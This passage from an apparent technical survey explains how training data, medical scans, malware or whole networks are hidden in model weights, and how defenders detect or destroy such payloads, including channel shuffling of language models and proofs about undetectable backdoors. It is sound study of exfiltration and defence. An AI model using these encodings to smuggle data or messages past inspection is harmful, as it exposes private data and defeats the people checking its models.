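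|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits, 18 per weight | 8.3 million bits | −0.14 | 0 | No |
| Correlation, weak | 455 images | +0.01 | 52.2 | Faintly, in the right layout |
| Correlation, strong | 455 images | −1.80 | 29.9 | Yes, in the right layout |
| Signs, weak | 56 images | +0.07 | 36.0 | Only a plot of the signs alone |
| Signs, strong | 56 images | −0.58 | 3.52 | Only a plot of the signs alone |
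| Labels, 49,000 synthetic images | 25 images | −0.69 | 7.60 | No |
| Labels, 98,000 synthetic images | 50 images | −1.41 | 8.05 | No |

Accuracy varies slightly between training runs, so the two small gains are not meaningful. The last column is partly inferred from how each encoding works, because Song and colleagues compared weight distributions but did not plot the weights as images.

### Low-order bits

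The first encoding starts after training has finished. The malicious code compresses some of the training data, encrypts it and writes the result over the lowest bits of every weight. With 18 bits per weight, the CIFAR-10 network holds

460,000 × 18 = 8,280,000 bits

or slightly more than a megabyte. About 1,000 of the greyscale pictures would fit uncompressed, and compression makes room for more. Whoever reads the bits back gets them exactly, which is why this encoding can use compression and encryption. A single wrong bit can ruin a compressed file. In a classifier of newsgroup posts, Song and colleagues stored 57 million bits this way, enough for 70% of the training documents.

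The number format explains why accuracy barely changes. Overwriting 18 of the 23 fraction bits leaves the sign, the exponent and the first five fraction bits intact. Even if all 18 bits change from 0 to 1, the fraction grows by only

(2^18 − 1) / 2^23 ≈ 1/32 ≈ 0.031

The format adds the fraction to 1 before scaling it, so the weight changes by at most about 3%. Here is the worst case for the weight −0.375:

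```
         sign  exponent   kept    overwritten           value

before    1    01111101   10000   000000000000000000   -0.375
after     1    01111101   10000   111111111111111111   -0.3828
```

In a plot where black stands for −0.5 and white for 0.5, this weight would darken by two of the 255 grey levels. An encrypted payload behaves like random bits and usually changes a weight by 1% or less, so the plot looks the same as before.

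An investigator could instead plot only the low bits. That would expose an unencrypted bitmap but not an encrypted one, because encrypted data looks like noise, as do the lowest bits of most ordinary weights.

OpenMined demonstrated a milder version by storing an image in a small digit classifier with more than 95% accuracy, using one bit per weight. The accuracy appeared unaffected. OpenMined also notes that a sender can make room by converting 32-bit weights to a 64-bit format, though this makes the file much larger. It puts the gain at 32 bits per weight, but only 29 of those add precision, because the other three lengthen the exponent.

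### Weights that copy a picture

For the second encoding, the malicious code adds a term to the loss:

−λ |r(θ, s)|

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, s is an equally long list of secret pixel values, and r is the Pearson correlation between them. Training now lowers the loss by classifying photographs well and by bringing r closer to 1 or −1. The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. The customer could mistake the added term for an ordinary regulariser such as weight decay.

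The correlation reaches 1 or −1 only when

θ = as + c

for some numbers a and c, which means that the weights are a rescaled copy of the picture. The minimum-to-maximum formula used for plotting weights removes both numbers. Take four pixels:

```
secret pixels                    0      51     204     255

weights, perfect correlation   -0.050  -0.030  0.030   0.050
plotted grey levels              0      51     204     255

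weights, good correlation      -0.048  -0.033  0.035   0.052
plotted grey levels              0      38     212     255
```

The second set of weights is a compromise between matching the picture and performing the network's task, but its plot is still close to the original. If a is negative, the plot is a photographic negative. Song and colleagues recover their images with this same formula, so plotting the weights extracts the payload.

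Song and colleagues treat the network's parameters as one long list, in which each picture takes up 1,024 consecutive entries. Plotting a convolutional layer filter by filter cuts the pictures into tiles of nine pixels, but laying out the same numbers in rows of 32 makes the pictures appear. Someone who doesn't know the width can try several, and a width that is off by one gives a slanted picture that is still recognisable.

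A histogram of the weights can also hint at hidden data. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the weights formed a bell curve around zero after normal training and a very different shape after correlated training. Weights that copy pixels also take on the pixels' distribution of light and dark. To notice this, the investigator needs to know what a normal histogram looks like for that kind of layer.

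This encoding uses one weight per pixel, and 455 pictures of 1,024 pixels occupy practically the whole network. It still stores much less information than the low-order bits do, because each pixel comes back blurred. If the pixels and the errors both follow bell curves, a weight whose correlation with its pixel is r conveys

−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits

At r = 0.9 this is 1.2 bits, compared with 18 for the low-order bits. But the correlated payload doesn't depend on exact digits, so small random changes to the weights would make a picture only slightly grainier, whereas they would scramble an encrypted file stored in the low-order bits.

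Hiding data in the weights reduces accuracy more when the task needs more of the network. Song and colleagues trained similar networks on the same collection of faces for two tasks. With strong correlation, a network that recognised gender lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy, and the recovered pictures had an error of 15.0. A network that recognised 530 individuals lost 1.44 points, and the error was 38.6.

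*FedCVESA* (Li, Zhang and Luo, 2026) adapts the method to federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared network on their own data and send only their weights to a central server. The server normally averages the weights, which would blur any picture that one participant's copy contained. In this attack, a malicious server adds the correlation term to the training of chosen participants. It then keeps those participants' values, instead of the average, for the weights that carry a picture. The attack relies on the strong assumption that the server can control what happens on the participants' machines.

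They tested the attack with ten participants and a ResNet-18 of 11.17 million parameters. Stealing one CIFAR-10 colour image from each of five participants left accuracy between 80.77% and 81.21% at every strength they tried. They then stole 500 images, which took up about 14% of the weights. Accuracy was 75.71% when these weights formed one continuous block and 80.85% when they were spread across the network, which also produced better images. A block takes up most of the weights in the layers it falls in, whereas scattered weights leave most of every layer available for classification.

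When a picture's pixels are scattered across the weights, a simple plot also fails to show the picture, even if the weights are correlated with it. Neighbouring pixels no longer sit in neighbouring weights, so only someone who knows which weights to collect, and in what order, can see the picture.

### One bit per sign

The third encoding asks less of each weight. The secret is a list of bits, written as sᵢ = 1 or −1, and training adds the penalty

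(λ / ℓ) Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

where ℓ is the number of weights. A weight with the right sign costs nothing, whatever its size. A weight with the wrong sign costs more the further it is from zero. About half the weights would have the right sign by chance, and the others need only cross zero.

A greyscale pixel takes eight bits, so a 1,024-pixel picture needs 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 signs, and the network has room for 56 pictures. With a strong penalty, the average pixel error was only 3.52. A wrong sign changes a pixel by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, depending on which of the eight bits it flips, and these amounts add up to 255. If the mistakes were spread evenly across the eight bits, about 3.52 / 255 = 1.4% of the signs were wrong. Song and colleagues stored raw pixels here because a raw picture is still recognisable after such errors, whereas a compressed or encrypted one would not be.

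Neurovision's text was also in the signs, but its weights all had the same size. In this encoding, the sizes vary and hide the signs, so an ordinary plot should look like noise. Plotting only the signs, 256 to a row, should show a stretched and striped outline of the picture, because every eighth column holds a pixel's highest bit, which depends on whether the pixel is lighter or darker than middle grey.

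The weight histogram is less suspicious than with correlation encoding. The weights cluster more closely around zero, but the L1 penalty, a common regulariser, has a similar effect in training that hides no data.

### Labels as a code

The fourth encoding works even if the attacker never sees the weights. The malicious code generates extra training images by a fixed recipe and gives each one a label that stands for a few secret bits. An image might, for instance, be black except for one pixel of pseudorandom brightness. The network has no pattern to learn from these labels, so it memorises them. Later the attacker regenerates the images, submits them to the model and reads the secret from the labels it predicts.

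A label from ten classes could carry three bits, but Song and colleagues used two synthetic images to carry four bits, enough for one pixel rounded to 16 shades of grey. Each stolen 1,024-pixel picture therefore needs 2,048 synthetic images. By this arithmetic, 49,000 synthetic images hold about 24 pictures and 98,000 hold about 48, though Song and colleagues report 25 and 50. In the larger test, the network was trained on almost twice as many synthetic images as real ones.

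Most of the pixel error may come from the rounding. If the decoder turns each shade back into the darkest of the 16 values that shade covers, the average error is 7.5 even when the network reproduces every label correctly. The measured errors were 7.60 and 8.05.

A classifier with two classes reveals one bit per answer. Song and colleagues still recovered 17 faces of 2,500 pixels each from a gender classifier by making 170,000 queries.

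They also trained networks with between 16 and 112 filters in the last convolutional layer. All had similar accuracy on their real task, but the smaller ones memorised far fewer of the synthetic labels. A customer who checks only accuracy would not notice how much spare capacity a network has.

The distribution of the weights was not visibly different from that of a normally trained network. The network spreads these labels over many weights, so an investigator cannot lay them out as a picture or read them as a set of bits. An investigator who tried the single-pixel test described earlier would submit nearly the same images as the attacker, but could not interpret the returned class labels without the recipe and the code.

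### How many low bits a network can spare

The figure of 18 bits applies to one network and one task. To see how it varies, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. They then wrote text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into the lowest bits of the weights, using one more bit of each weight at each step, and measured the accuracy each time.

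Their convolutional network has 1,625,142 weights and could spare 22 bits in each:

1,625,142 × 22 = 35,753,124 bits ≈ 4.5 megabytes

The paper gives the total as "34.1MB", but by its own figures this is megabits, and the whole file contains only 6.5 megabytes of weights. The paper makes the same mistake for its transformer, where 175.7 million weights with 24 bits each come to about 527 megabytes, not 3.92 gigabytes.

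Accuracy does not decline steadily as the payload grows. In the convolutional network's last layer, 21 bits made no real difference. With 22 bits, accuracy fell from about 75% to 71%, with 24 bits to 56% and with 27 bits to 25%. The number format again accounts for much of this:

| Low bits overwritten | Largest possible change to a weight |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.2% |
| 18 | 3% |
| 20 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 50% |
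| 24 | Less than fourfold |
| 25 | Less than sixteenfold |

A payload of more than 23 bits per weight overwrites part of the exponent. A 22-bit payload leaves only the sign, the exponent and one fraction bit intact. This changes some weights by up to half, so a plot would look coarser than the original. But an investigator seldom has the original, and graininess alone is weak evidence of hidden data.

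A network that is only 73.5% accurate may not need precise weights, so these results don't carry over directly to other tasks. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), a follow-up from the same research group, tested ten kinds of model on the same malware data. A similar convolutional network had 20 spare bits in each of its 1,489,674 weights, enough to hide 3.72 megabytes. VGG16 also had 20 spare bits in each of its 14.7 million weights, enough for 36.8 megabytes.

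InceptionV3 was the exception. The researchers had retrained its last layers for the malware task, and they could overwrite 25 bits of each weight there without hurting accuracy. In the weights kept from its training on photographs, they could overwrite only 14. Accuracy dropped steeply at 16 bits, even though no weight had changed by more than 0.8%. The study doesn't explain why these weights were more sensitive, but it shows that one can't estimate a network's capacity by multiplying its number of weights by a standard number of bits.

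Zhang and colleagues cite a study called EvilModel, which looked for weights with almost no influence on the output and overwrote all 32 bits of each one. It placed 36.9 megabytes of data in a 178-megabyte AlexNet, reducing the network's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Engineers who want smaller models are also interested in this spare capacity. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, measured how many low-order bits nine convolutional networks could lose before accuracy fell by more than 1%, then stored the weights at lower precision. This saved a lot of energy in almost every case. The lower precision also removes most of the space that a payload hidden in the low-order bits would use.

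### Medical scans stored as codes

Hospitals sometimes let outside researchers train models on a secure platform, often called a data lake, from which they may export models but not images. Medical scans are large, so a thief hiding them in an exported model needs strong compression. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) trained a neural network to compress scans. Its compressed CT scans were about 67 times smaller than ordinary lossless compression could make them.

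They put these codes in the lowest 16 bits of each weight. In one version of the attack, the thief also has to export the network that decompresses the scans, and that network carries the codes. The network is 627 megabytes, so it has room for about 313 megabytes of codes. Using more than 16 bits per weight damaged the decompression network, and flaws appeared in the recovered scans.

The codes were as fragile as any compressed file, and a little random noise added to the weights made them unreadable. The researchers could store the codes in a less compressed form that tolerates noise, but this form is 30 to 40 times larger, so the same network holds only four CT scans or 42 MRI scans.

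In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) hid scans as numerical codes instead of bits. Using similar scans from elsewhere, they trained an encoder to turn each slice of a scan into a code of 512 numbers and a generator to turn the code back into a picture. The codes for the scans to be stolen then serve as the starting weights of an ordinary medical network, which trains on its own task with every weight free to change. After export, the thief reads the weights in groups of 512 and passes each group to the generator.

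An MRI slice of 240×240 pixels has 57,600 values, so its code is more than 100 times shorter. At full capacity, a 30-megabyte network held 99 MRI volumes of 153 slices each:

99 × 153 × 512 = 7,755,264 numbers

That is nearly all of the network's 7.8 million parameters.

Most of the detailed measurements use a smaller payload of 1,641 MRI slices (roughly 11 volumes), which fills about a tenth of the network. The similarity between the recovered and original slices was 83.2 on a scale where 100 means identical, and it fell to 68.2 after a round of fine-tuning meant to destroy hidden data. Adding the payload lowered the network's score at outlining brain tumours from 77.0 to 73.9, although someone without a payload-free model to compare might attribute the difference to ordinary variation.

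Similarity was lower for other scans, at 64.4 for chest X-rays and 53.2 for abdominal CT scans. On the MRI data, the low-bit method of Li, Ayache and Delingette gave much better pictures, with a similarity of 95.4 and no loss on the task. But it could store only 67 images, and its reconstructions collapsed after pruning, which removes small weights, or quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. The pictures from Thellier and colleagues' method got worse gradually, even with weights cut to four bits.

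They got this robustness partly by adding noise to the codes while training the generator, which made it produce similar pictures for similar codes. Without the noise, similarity after fine-tuning was 53.5 instead of 68.2.

#### Why the codes look like ordinary weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the layer's size. Thellier and colleagues trained the encoder to produce codes that match these random weights in average, spread, symmetry and tail thickness, so a histogram of the codes resembles that of a new network. After training on the task, the distribution of the weights differed from that of a network with no hidden data by 0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical. Without the matching, the difference was 0.18.

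Plotting the 512 numbers in the code doesn't reveal the brain image either, however they are arranged, because each number can affect the whole slice and neighbouring numbers need not describe neighbouring places. In the correlated encoding, each weight stands for one pixel, so plotting the weights at the right row width shows the picture.

The generator stores what brain scans generally look like. The code only specifies which of the generator's possible pictures to produce, and another generator would turn the same code into a different picture. Someone who has the weights but not the generator lacks most of the information needed to produce the picture.

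For the same reason, a generator trained on brain scans may produce something like a brain from weights that contain no hidden data. A plausible picture therefore doesn't prove theft, although a match with a particular patient's scan would. Thellier and colleagues did not test whether their reconstructions identify patients or preserve what a doctor would need. Even when the histograms match, hidden data may leave other statistical traces, such as correlations between weights.

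### A second network in the same weights

The payload can also be another network. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to do two jobs, depending on the order in which the weights are read. A tiny filter shows the idea:

```
usual order      secret order

 1  -1            1   1
 1  -1           -1  -1
```

Both filters contain the same four numbers. The first detects vertical edges and the second, which swaps two of the weights, detects horizontal ones. For a whole network with weights w and a secret reordering π, training minimises

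L_public(w) + L_secret(w_π)

where w_π means the same weights in the secret order. A short password is enough to generate the reordering for every layer.

Sharing the weights barely affected accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 94.45%, and one trained only on CIFAR-100 reached 75.14%. A single ResNet-50 that learned one task with its weights in the usual order and the other with them in the secret order scored 94.33% and 75.15%. With four tasks and four orders, no task lost more than 0.62 percentage points. One set of weights can therefore hold several complete networks, none of which occupies an identifiable part of the file.

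A plot shows the weights in their usual order, so the hidden network's filters appear scrambled. The networks in these experiments used batch normalisation, which stores statistics about typical activations, and each secret order needed its own set. An unexplained second set in the file would still be suspicious. Guo and colleagues also tested a kind of normalisation that stores no such statistics, and accuracy was slightly lower in most cases.

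The weights in a convolutional layer with 36,864 of them can be arranged in about 10^152,336 ways, which is too many to try. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether any order performs a given secret task well enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This result concerns the hardest cases, which the proof builds from simple linear models, and doesn't establish that a particular trained network would withstand a clever search.

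A search could also find a working network where none had been hidden. Guo and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, with nothing hidden in it, and rearranged its weights to resemble a separate CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.84% for a deliberately hidden network of the same design.

This works because an arbitrary order can contain a great deal of information. Choosing one of 10^152,336 arrangements takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits for every weight in the layer. That is enough to describe a rough copy of another network, so the rearrangement supplied the information the weights lacked. A password of a few hundred bits can't hold that much, so if one turns a file into a working second network, that network was already in the weights.

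## Detecting and removing hidden data

A defender who receives a model file can look for a payload, or alter the weights in the hope of destroying any hidden data. Detection is easy when the file is supposed to be a well-known public model, because comparing it with the official release exposes any change. If the attacker trained the model, there is no clean copy to compare it with, so the defender has to rely on statistics.

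### Comparing weight distributions

The histogram of the weights can reveal the correlated encoding and sometimes the sign encoding. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two histograms, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The measure is zero when the two weight histograms are identical. In their study of medical scans hidden as codes, Thellier and colleagues used it to compare three attacks with clean networks trained under the same settings. The Transpose attack, which trains a classifier to produce memorised images when its layers are run in reverse, scored 0.08. Their own attack scored between 0.01 and 0.06. The low-bit attack scored 0.00 because changing a weight's last digits hardly moves it along the histogram. They don't report a score between two clean networks, which a defender would need to set an alarm threshold.

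### Testing the low-order bits for randomness

Another approach is to split the data into bytes and calculate their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of bytes with a given value, and the sum runs over all 256 values. Random bytes score close to the maximum of 8. Plain English text can't exceed 7, because the first bit of every character's byte is 0. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) used a standard entropy test to find encrypted model files in phone apps. The test can work on whole files because ordinary weights have similar exponents, which makes some byte values much more common than others.

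The lowest bits of ordinary weights don't have this regularity. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^−25 apart, so the last eight bits run through all 256 patterns every 2^−17, or about 0.0000076. The density of weights hardly changes over such a short range, so every pattern is about equally common. The patterns in encrypted data are also equally common, so the test can't distinguish it from the low bits of ordinary weights.

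Larger payloads are easier to notice because the higher fraction bits are less random. For example, where small weights outnumber large ones, the first fraction bit is more often 0 than 1, and an encrypted payload that reached it would remove the imbalance. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only seven fraction bits, so if a model was converted from it to 32 bits, the last 16 bits of every weight should be zeros, and any other value there is suspicious.

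A defender may notice that the weights' bits differ from what training would produce, but can't read an encrypted payload without the key.

### Turning weight files into images

In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) trained an image classifier to recognise infected model files. They split each 32-bit weight into four bytes and treated each byte as a grey pixel. The weight 0.1, for example, becomes 61, 204, 204 and 205, and a 16-bit payload would replace the last two values. They arranged the first bytes of all the weights into one square picture, the second bytes into another, and so on. They then placed the four pictures side by side and shrank the combined image to 100×100 or 256×256 pixels.

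A convolutional network then converts the picture into a short list of numbers. Training moves the lists for two clean models closer together and the lists for a clean and an infected model further apart. A new file gets the label of the nearest training example or of the nearer group average.

The pair's earlier detector, described in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, needed about 40,000 training models and worked only when the payload took up at least half of each weight. The new one trained on three clean networks and three infected copies, and was tested on designs it had not seen:

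| Low bits overwritten in each weight | Accuracy on small networks (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 55% to 65% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

The accuracies reported here are the best at each payload size across two classifier designs and two labelling rules. On networks with 10 to 100 million weights, the better classifier was at least 70% accurate for payloads of 6 bits or more, and 100% accurate for payloads of 16 bits or more.

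A real defender doesn't know the payload's size. The best detector across all sizes scored about 85% on a measure that gives half its weight to clean models. Its accuracy on clean models was therefore at least 70%, so it may have wrongly flagged up to 30% of them. If one model in 1,000 were infected, a 30% false alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms for each infected model. The estimate is also rough, because the test included only five clean networks.

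The payloads were malware samples, apparently unencrypted, repeated until they filled the chosen bits of every weight. Program code has patterns that encrypted data lacks, so these results may not hold for an encrypted payload.

Gilkarov and Dubin also tried their detectors on MaleficNet, an attack that hides each bit of its payload in small changes to many weights and adds an error-correcting code. The best detectors were 80% accurate. There were 13 infected models and three clean ones, so labelling every model infected would have been 81% accurate. However, they kept only detectors that were at least 60% accurate on infected models and at least 60% accurate on clean ones.

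Malware in a weight file does no harm until a program extracts and runs it, so a defender can also watch what happens when the file loads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes ModelShield, a monitor that caught all 29 disguised attacks in a test and found 41 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. One repository advertised a model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. Monitoring can't stop the theft of training data, because the thief reads the weights on another computer.

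### Removing a payload without finding it

Sanitisation alters every suspect model, so the defender doesn't have to detect hidden data first. The simplest method is to overwrite the low-order bits with random bits, as Song and colleagues recommend. An encrypted payload resembles random bits, so if it doesn't reduce accuracy, random bits in the same places shouldn't either. The defender doesn't know how many bits the attacker used, but can overwrite more and more until accuracy starts to fall.

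Rounding the weights to fewer bits, or quantisation, also removes the low-order digits. It does little to a picture in the weights, because the formula for plotting them as 256 grey levels is itself a form of 8-bit rounding. The other common methods are pruning and fine-tuning, which means training the network further. The effects on each encoding, partly inferred from how the encodings work, are:

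| Encoding | Overwriting low bits | Rounding to 8 bits | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Destroys it | Destroys it | Destroys it | Destroys it |
| Pictures correlated with the weights | Almost no effect | Little effect | Merges the middle greys | Probably blurs them |
| Signs | No effect | Loses weights near zero | Loses the smallest weights | Probably flips some |
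| Labels of synthetic images | Probably little effect | Probably little effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| MaleficNet | Probably little effect | Unclear | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Codes for medical scans | Little effect | Gradual loss of quality | Gradual loss of quality | Gradual loss of quality |

*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pruning and fine-tuning could remove MaleficNet payloads from five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Pruning half the weights reduced accuracy by at most 3% of its original value but left every payload readable. Pruning 75% destroyed the payload in the three largest networks, but they kept only 76% to 79% of their original accuracy. In the smallest network, the payload was still readable after 95% of the weights were pruned, by which point the network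 was useless. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning destroyed the payload in only one of the five networks.

Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, report much larger accuracy losses from pruning. Removing 1% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 80.8% to 55.4%. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, and they may have removed weights regardless of size. They also added random noise to every weight. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 hardly affected accuracy or the MaleficNet payloads. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 destroyed the payloads but left most of the networks no more accurate than guessing.

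### Fine-tuning the early layers hardest

Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, tried to make fine-tuning more destructive without losing accuracy. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes later layers more than early ones, but they did the opposite, because the attacks they studied depend on the early layers. In a network with L layers, the rate for layer ℓ is

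0.01 × (0.0001 / 0.01)^((ℓ − 1) / (L − 1))

With five layers, the rates are 0.01, 0.0032, 0.001, 0.00032 and 0.0001.

They tested this on the Transpose attack with three collections of medical images. The table shows how similar the stolen images are to the originals, out of 100, and the classifier's AUC, in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Treatment | Skin: similarity | Skin: AUC | Chest X-rays: similarity | Chest X-rays: AUC | Large chest X-rays: similarity | Large chest X-rays: AUC |
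|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 88.1 | 85.4 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.2 | 86.9 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| High rate in every layer | 13.6 | 85.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 30.5 | 50.0 |
| High rate in early layers | 11.5 | 87.8 | 20.7 | 74.3 | 13.3 | 66.2 |

The new method removed the most image detail in all three cases and took 27% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. AUC rose on the X-rays, partly because the attack had left those classifiers poorly trained, but accuracy on the large X-rays fell from 64.6% to 55.3%.

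Thellier and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the stolen images. For the skin images, the new classifier's AUC was 81.7% before sanitisation and 51.1% afterwards, which is close to guessing.

Every kind of fine-tuning tested destroyed codes hidden in the low-order bits. This attack was easy to defeat, because the version tested lost precision even without any defence. The new method also failed to restore the classifier's performance on the large X-rays, where the network was a DenseNet-121.

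According to the 2025 study, an attacker could instead put the codes into the starting weights, as the same group did in 2026. The brain scans hidden in that attack stayed recognisable after fine-tuning with the new method. The method also lowered a clean network's score at outlining tumours from 77.0 to 75.8. Thellier and colleagues suggest that defenders may need to rearrange the weights instead of slightly changing their values.

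### Reordering the channels

Because the order of a layer's filters is arbitrary, a defender can shuffle a whole layer without changing the network's output:

1. Choose a random order for the layer's filters.
2. Put the filters, their biases and any batch normalisation values in that order.
3. Put the next layer's input channels in the same order.
4. Repeat with a new random order for the next layer.

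Write the shuffle as a matrix P, which rearranges a list of numbers, and its reverse as Pᵀ. ReLU treats each number separately, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. This means that

W₂Pᵀ · ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP · ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

because PᵀP shuffles the list and then restores it. Here is a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, run on the input (1, 1):

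```
          W1         W2          hidden values     output

before    1  2       5  6  7     3  0  4           43
          1 -3
          0  4

after     0  4       7  5  6     4  3  0           43
          1  2
          1 -3
```

Reading the weights in file order gave 1, 2, 1, −3, 0, 4, 5, 6, 7 before the reordering and gives 0, 4, 1, 2, 1, −3, 7, 5, 6 after it. Error correction can repair some wrong values, but it can't recover the payload when most of it is in the wrong place.

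In *NeuPerm*, shuffling moved 76% of the parameters in DenseNet-121, 80% in ResNet-50, 88% in ResNet-101 and all of them in VGG11. Accuracy stayed the same except for a drop of 0.002 percentage points in VGG11, which came from rounding. Data hidden with MaleficNet became unreadable in every network tested. Partial shuffles worked only if they moved at least 40% of the parameters.

The gaps in coverage come from skip connections, which add a layer's input to a later layer's output. The two sets of channels must be in the same order, so Gilkarov and Dubin did not reorder those layers. This leaves about 5 million weights in place in ResNet-50. With 18 low-order bits per weight, they could hold 11 megabytes of hidden data, so a defender should overwrite those bits as well.

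Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues avoid the gaps by restoring the original order after each layer while the network runs. This covers every convolutional and fully connected layer but makes the network 26% to 48% slower.

An attacker may be able to undo the shuffle, because it leaves each filter's contents unchanged. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that someone could sort the filters by their values before hiding the data, then sort them again before reading it. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies how to put shuffled neurons back in order, even after fine-tuning has altered their weights. The work was meant to help recover watermarks that prove ownership, but a thief could use the same idea to recover hidden data.

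Shuffling would leave some hidden pictures partly or completely visible. The nine weights of a 3×3 filter tile stay together, so a correlated picture would be cut into strips of nine pixels, which someone might reassemble. Pixels can't change places, so a first-layer unit that reads them directly would keep all its weights in order, and the text in Neurovision would be untouched.

Reordering also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so it can't remove trojans or any data that an attacker reads through those outputs, such as secrets stored in the labels of synthetic images.

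### Full coverage in language models

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) extended the defence to every weight matrix of a language model, whereas NeuPerm had moved only about 60% of the parameters in a small Llama model. In such models, every layer reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers. Wood and Stringer shuffled that list once and rearranged every layer to match, then separately shuffled the units inside each layer's fully connected part.

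They also require every item to move, because a random shuffle can leave some in place, especially when there are few of them. In the small model TinyLlama, one type of weight matrix has only four movable blocks, and NeuPerm's shuffles failed to destroy MaleficNet there 23% of the time. The new method destroyed the payload in every trial, including those with low-bit and sign encodings.

Shuffling can slightly change a model's output because computers round sums differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the models' usual 16-bit precision, the shuffled and original versions agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of one) in at least 98.7% of cases for TinyLlama and 98.6% for the larger Mistral 7B. With mild 8-bit rounding, agreement was 97.6% and 98.4%. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell to 96.9% in the worst trial. When TinyLlama ran at 32-bit precision, the two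 versions always agreed.

The same principle should work for convolutional networks with skip connections. All the layers that add to one connection would use the same channel order, which would close NeuPerm's gaps without slowing the network. Wood and Stringer tested only language models. Convolutional networks often run at 32-bit precision, so rounding should matter less. The colour channels, the positions within each filter and the output classes would still have to keep their original order.

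### Messages in the order itself

If the order of the channels doesn't affect the output, it can also carry a message. Three channels, A, B and C, have six possible orders, enough for two bits:

```
ABC = 00     ACB = 01     BAC = 10     BCA = 11
```

The reader has to know which channel is A, so both sides agree on a rule for sorting the channels by their weights. With 512 channels there are 512! orders, which can carry

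log₂(512!) = log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + … + log₂ 512 ≈ 3,875 bits

or 484 bytes. If each of the 512 filters has 512 input channels and 3×3 weights, the layer's low-order bits could hold about 11,000 times as much. By the same calculation, all the hidden layers of VGG16 could carry about 117,000 bits in their order, enough for four uncompressed CIFAR-10 images.

Wood and Stringer used this method to hide a 704-kilobyte animation in Mistral 7B and recovered it perfectly. The weights keep their exact values, so their histogram doesn't change, and a plot of them looks no more unusual than before.

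A defender who knows the sorting rule can sometimes rule out a hidden message. In the example above, the orders CAB and CBA don't represent any data, so a network in either order can't contain a message in this code. Larger layers also have unused orders. But if the rule depends on a secret key, the defender can't check for unused orders, and every order looks equally likely. Wood and Stringer conclude that defenders should shuffle every untrusted model, which destroys any hidden message, even one that can't be detected.

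### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some training methods, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof depends on certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, or about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, being as hard as cryptographers assume. One remedy the paper discusses is for the customer to supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training used them.

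An attacker who can only choose labels for the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind such a backdoor with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from examples, so the defender can rerun that procedure. However, some of the defender's examples must contain the trigger, and the weights don't provide these examples. In one of Kaneko's experiments on language models, an existing method of trigger reconstruction supplied labels good enough for moderately complex rules, but more complex rules needed more examples.
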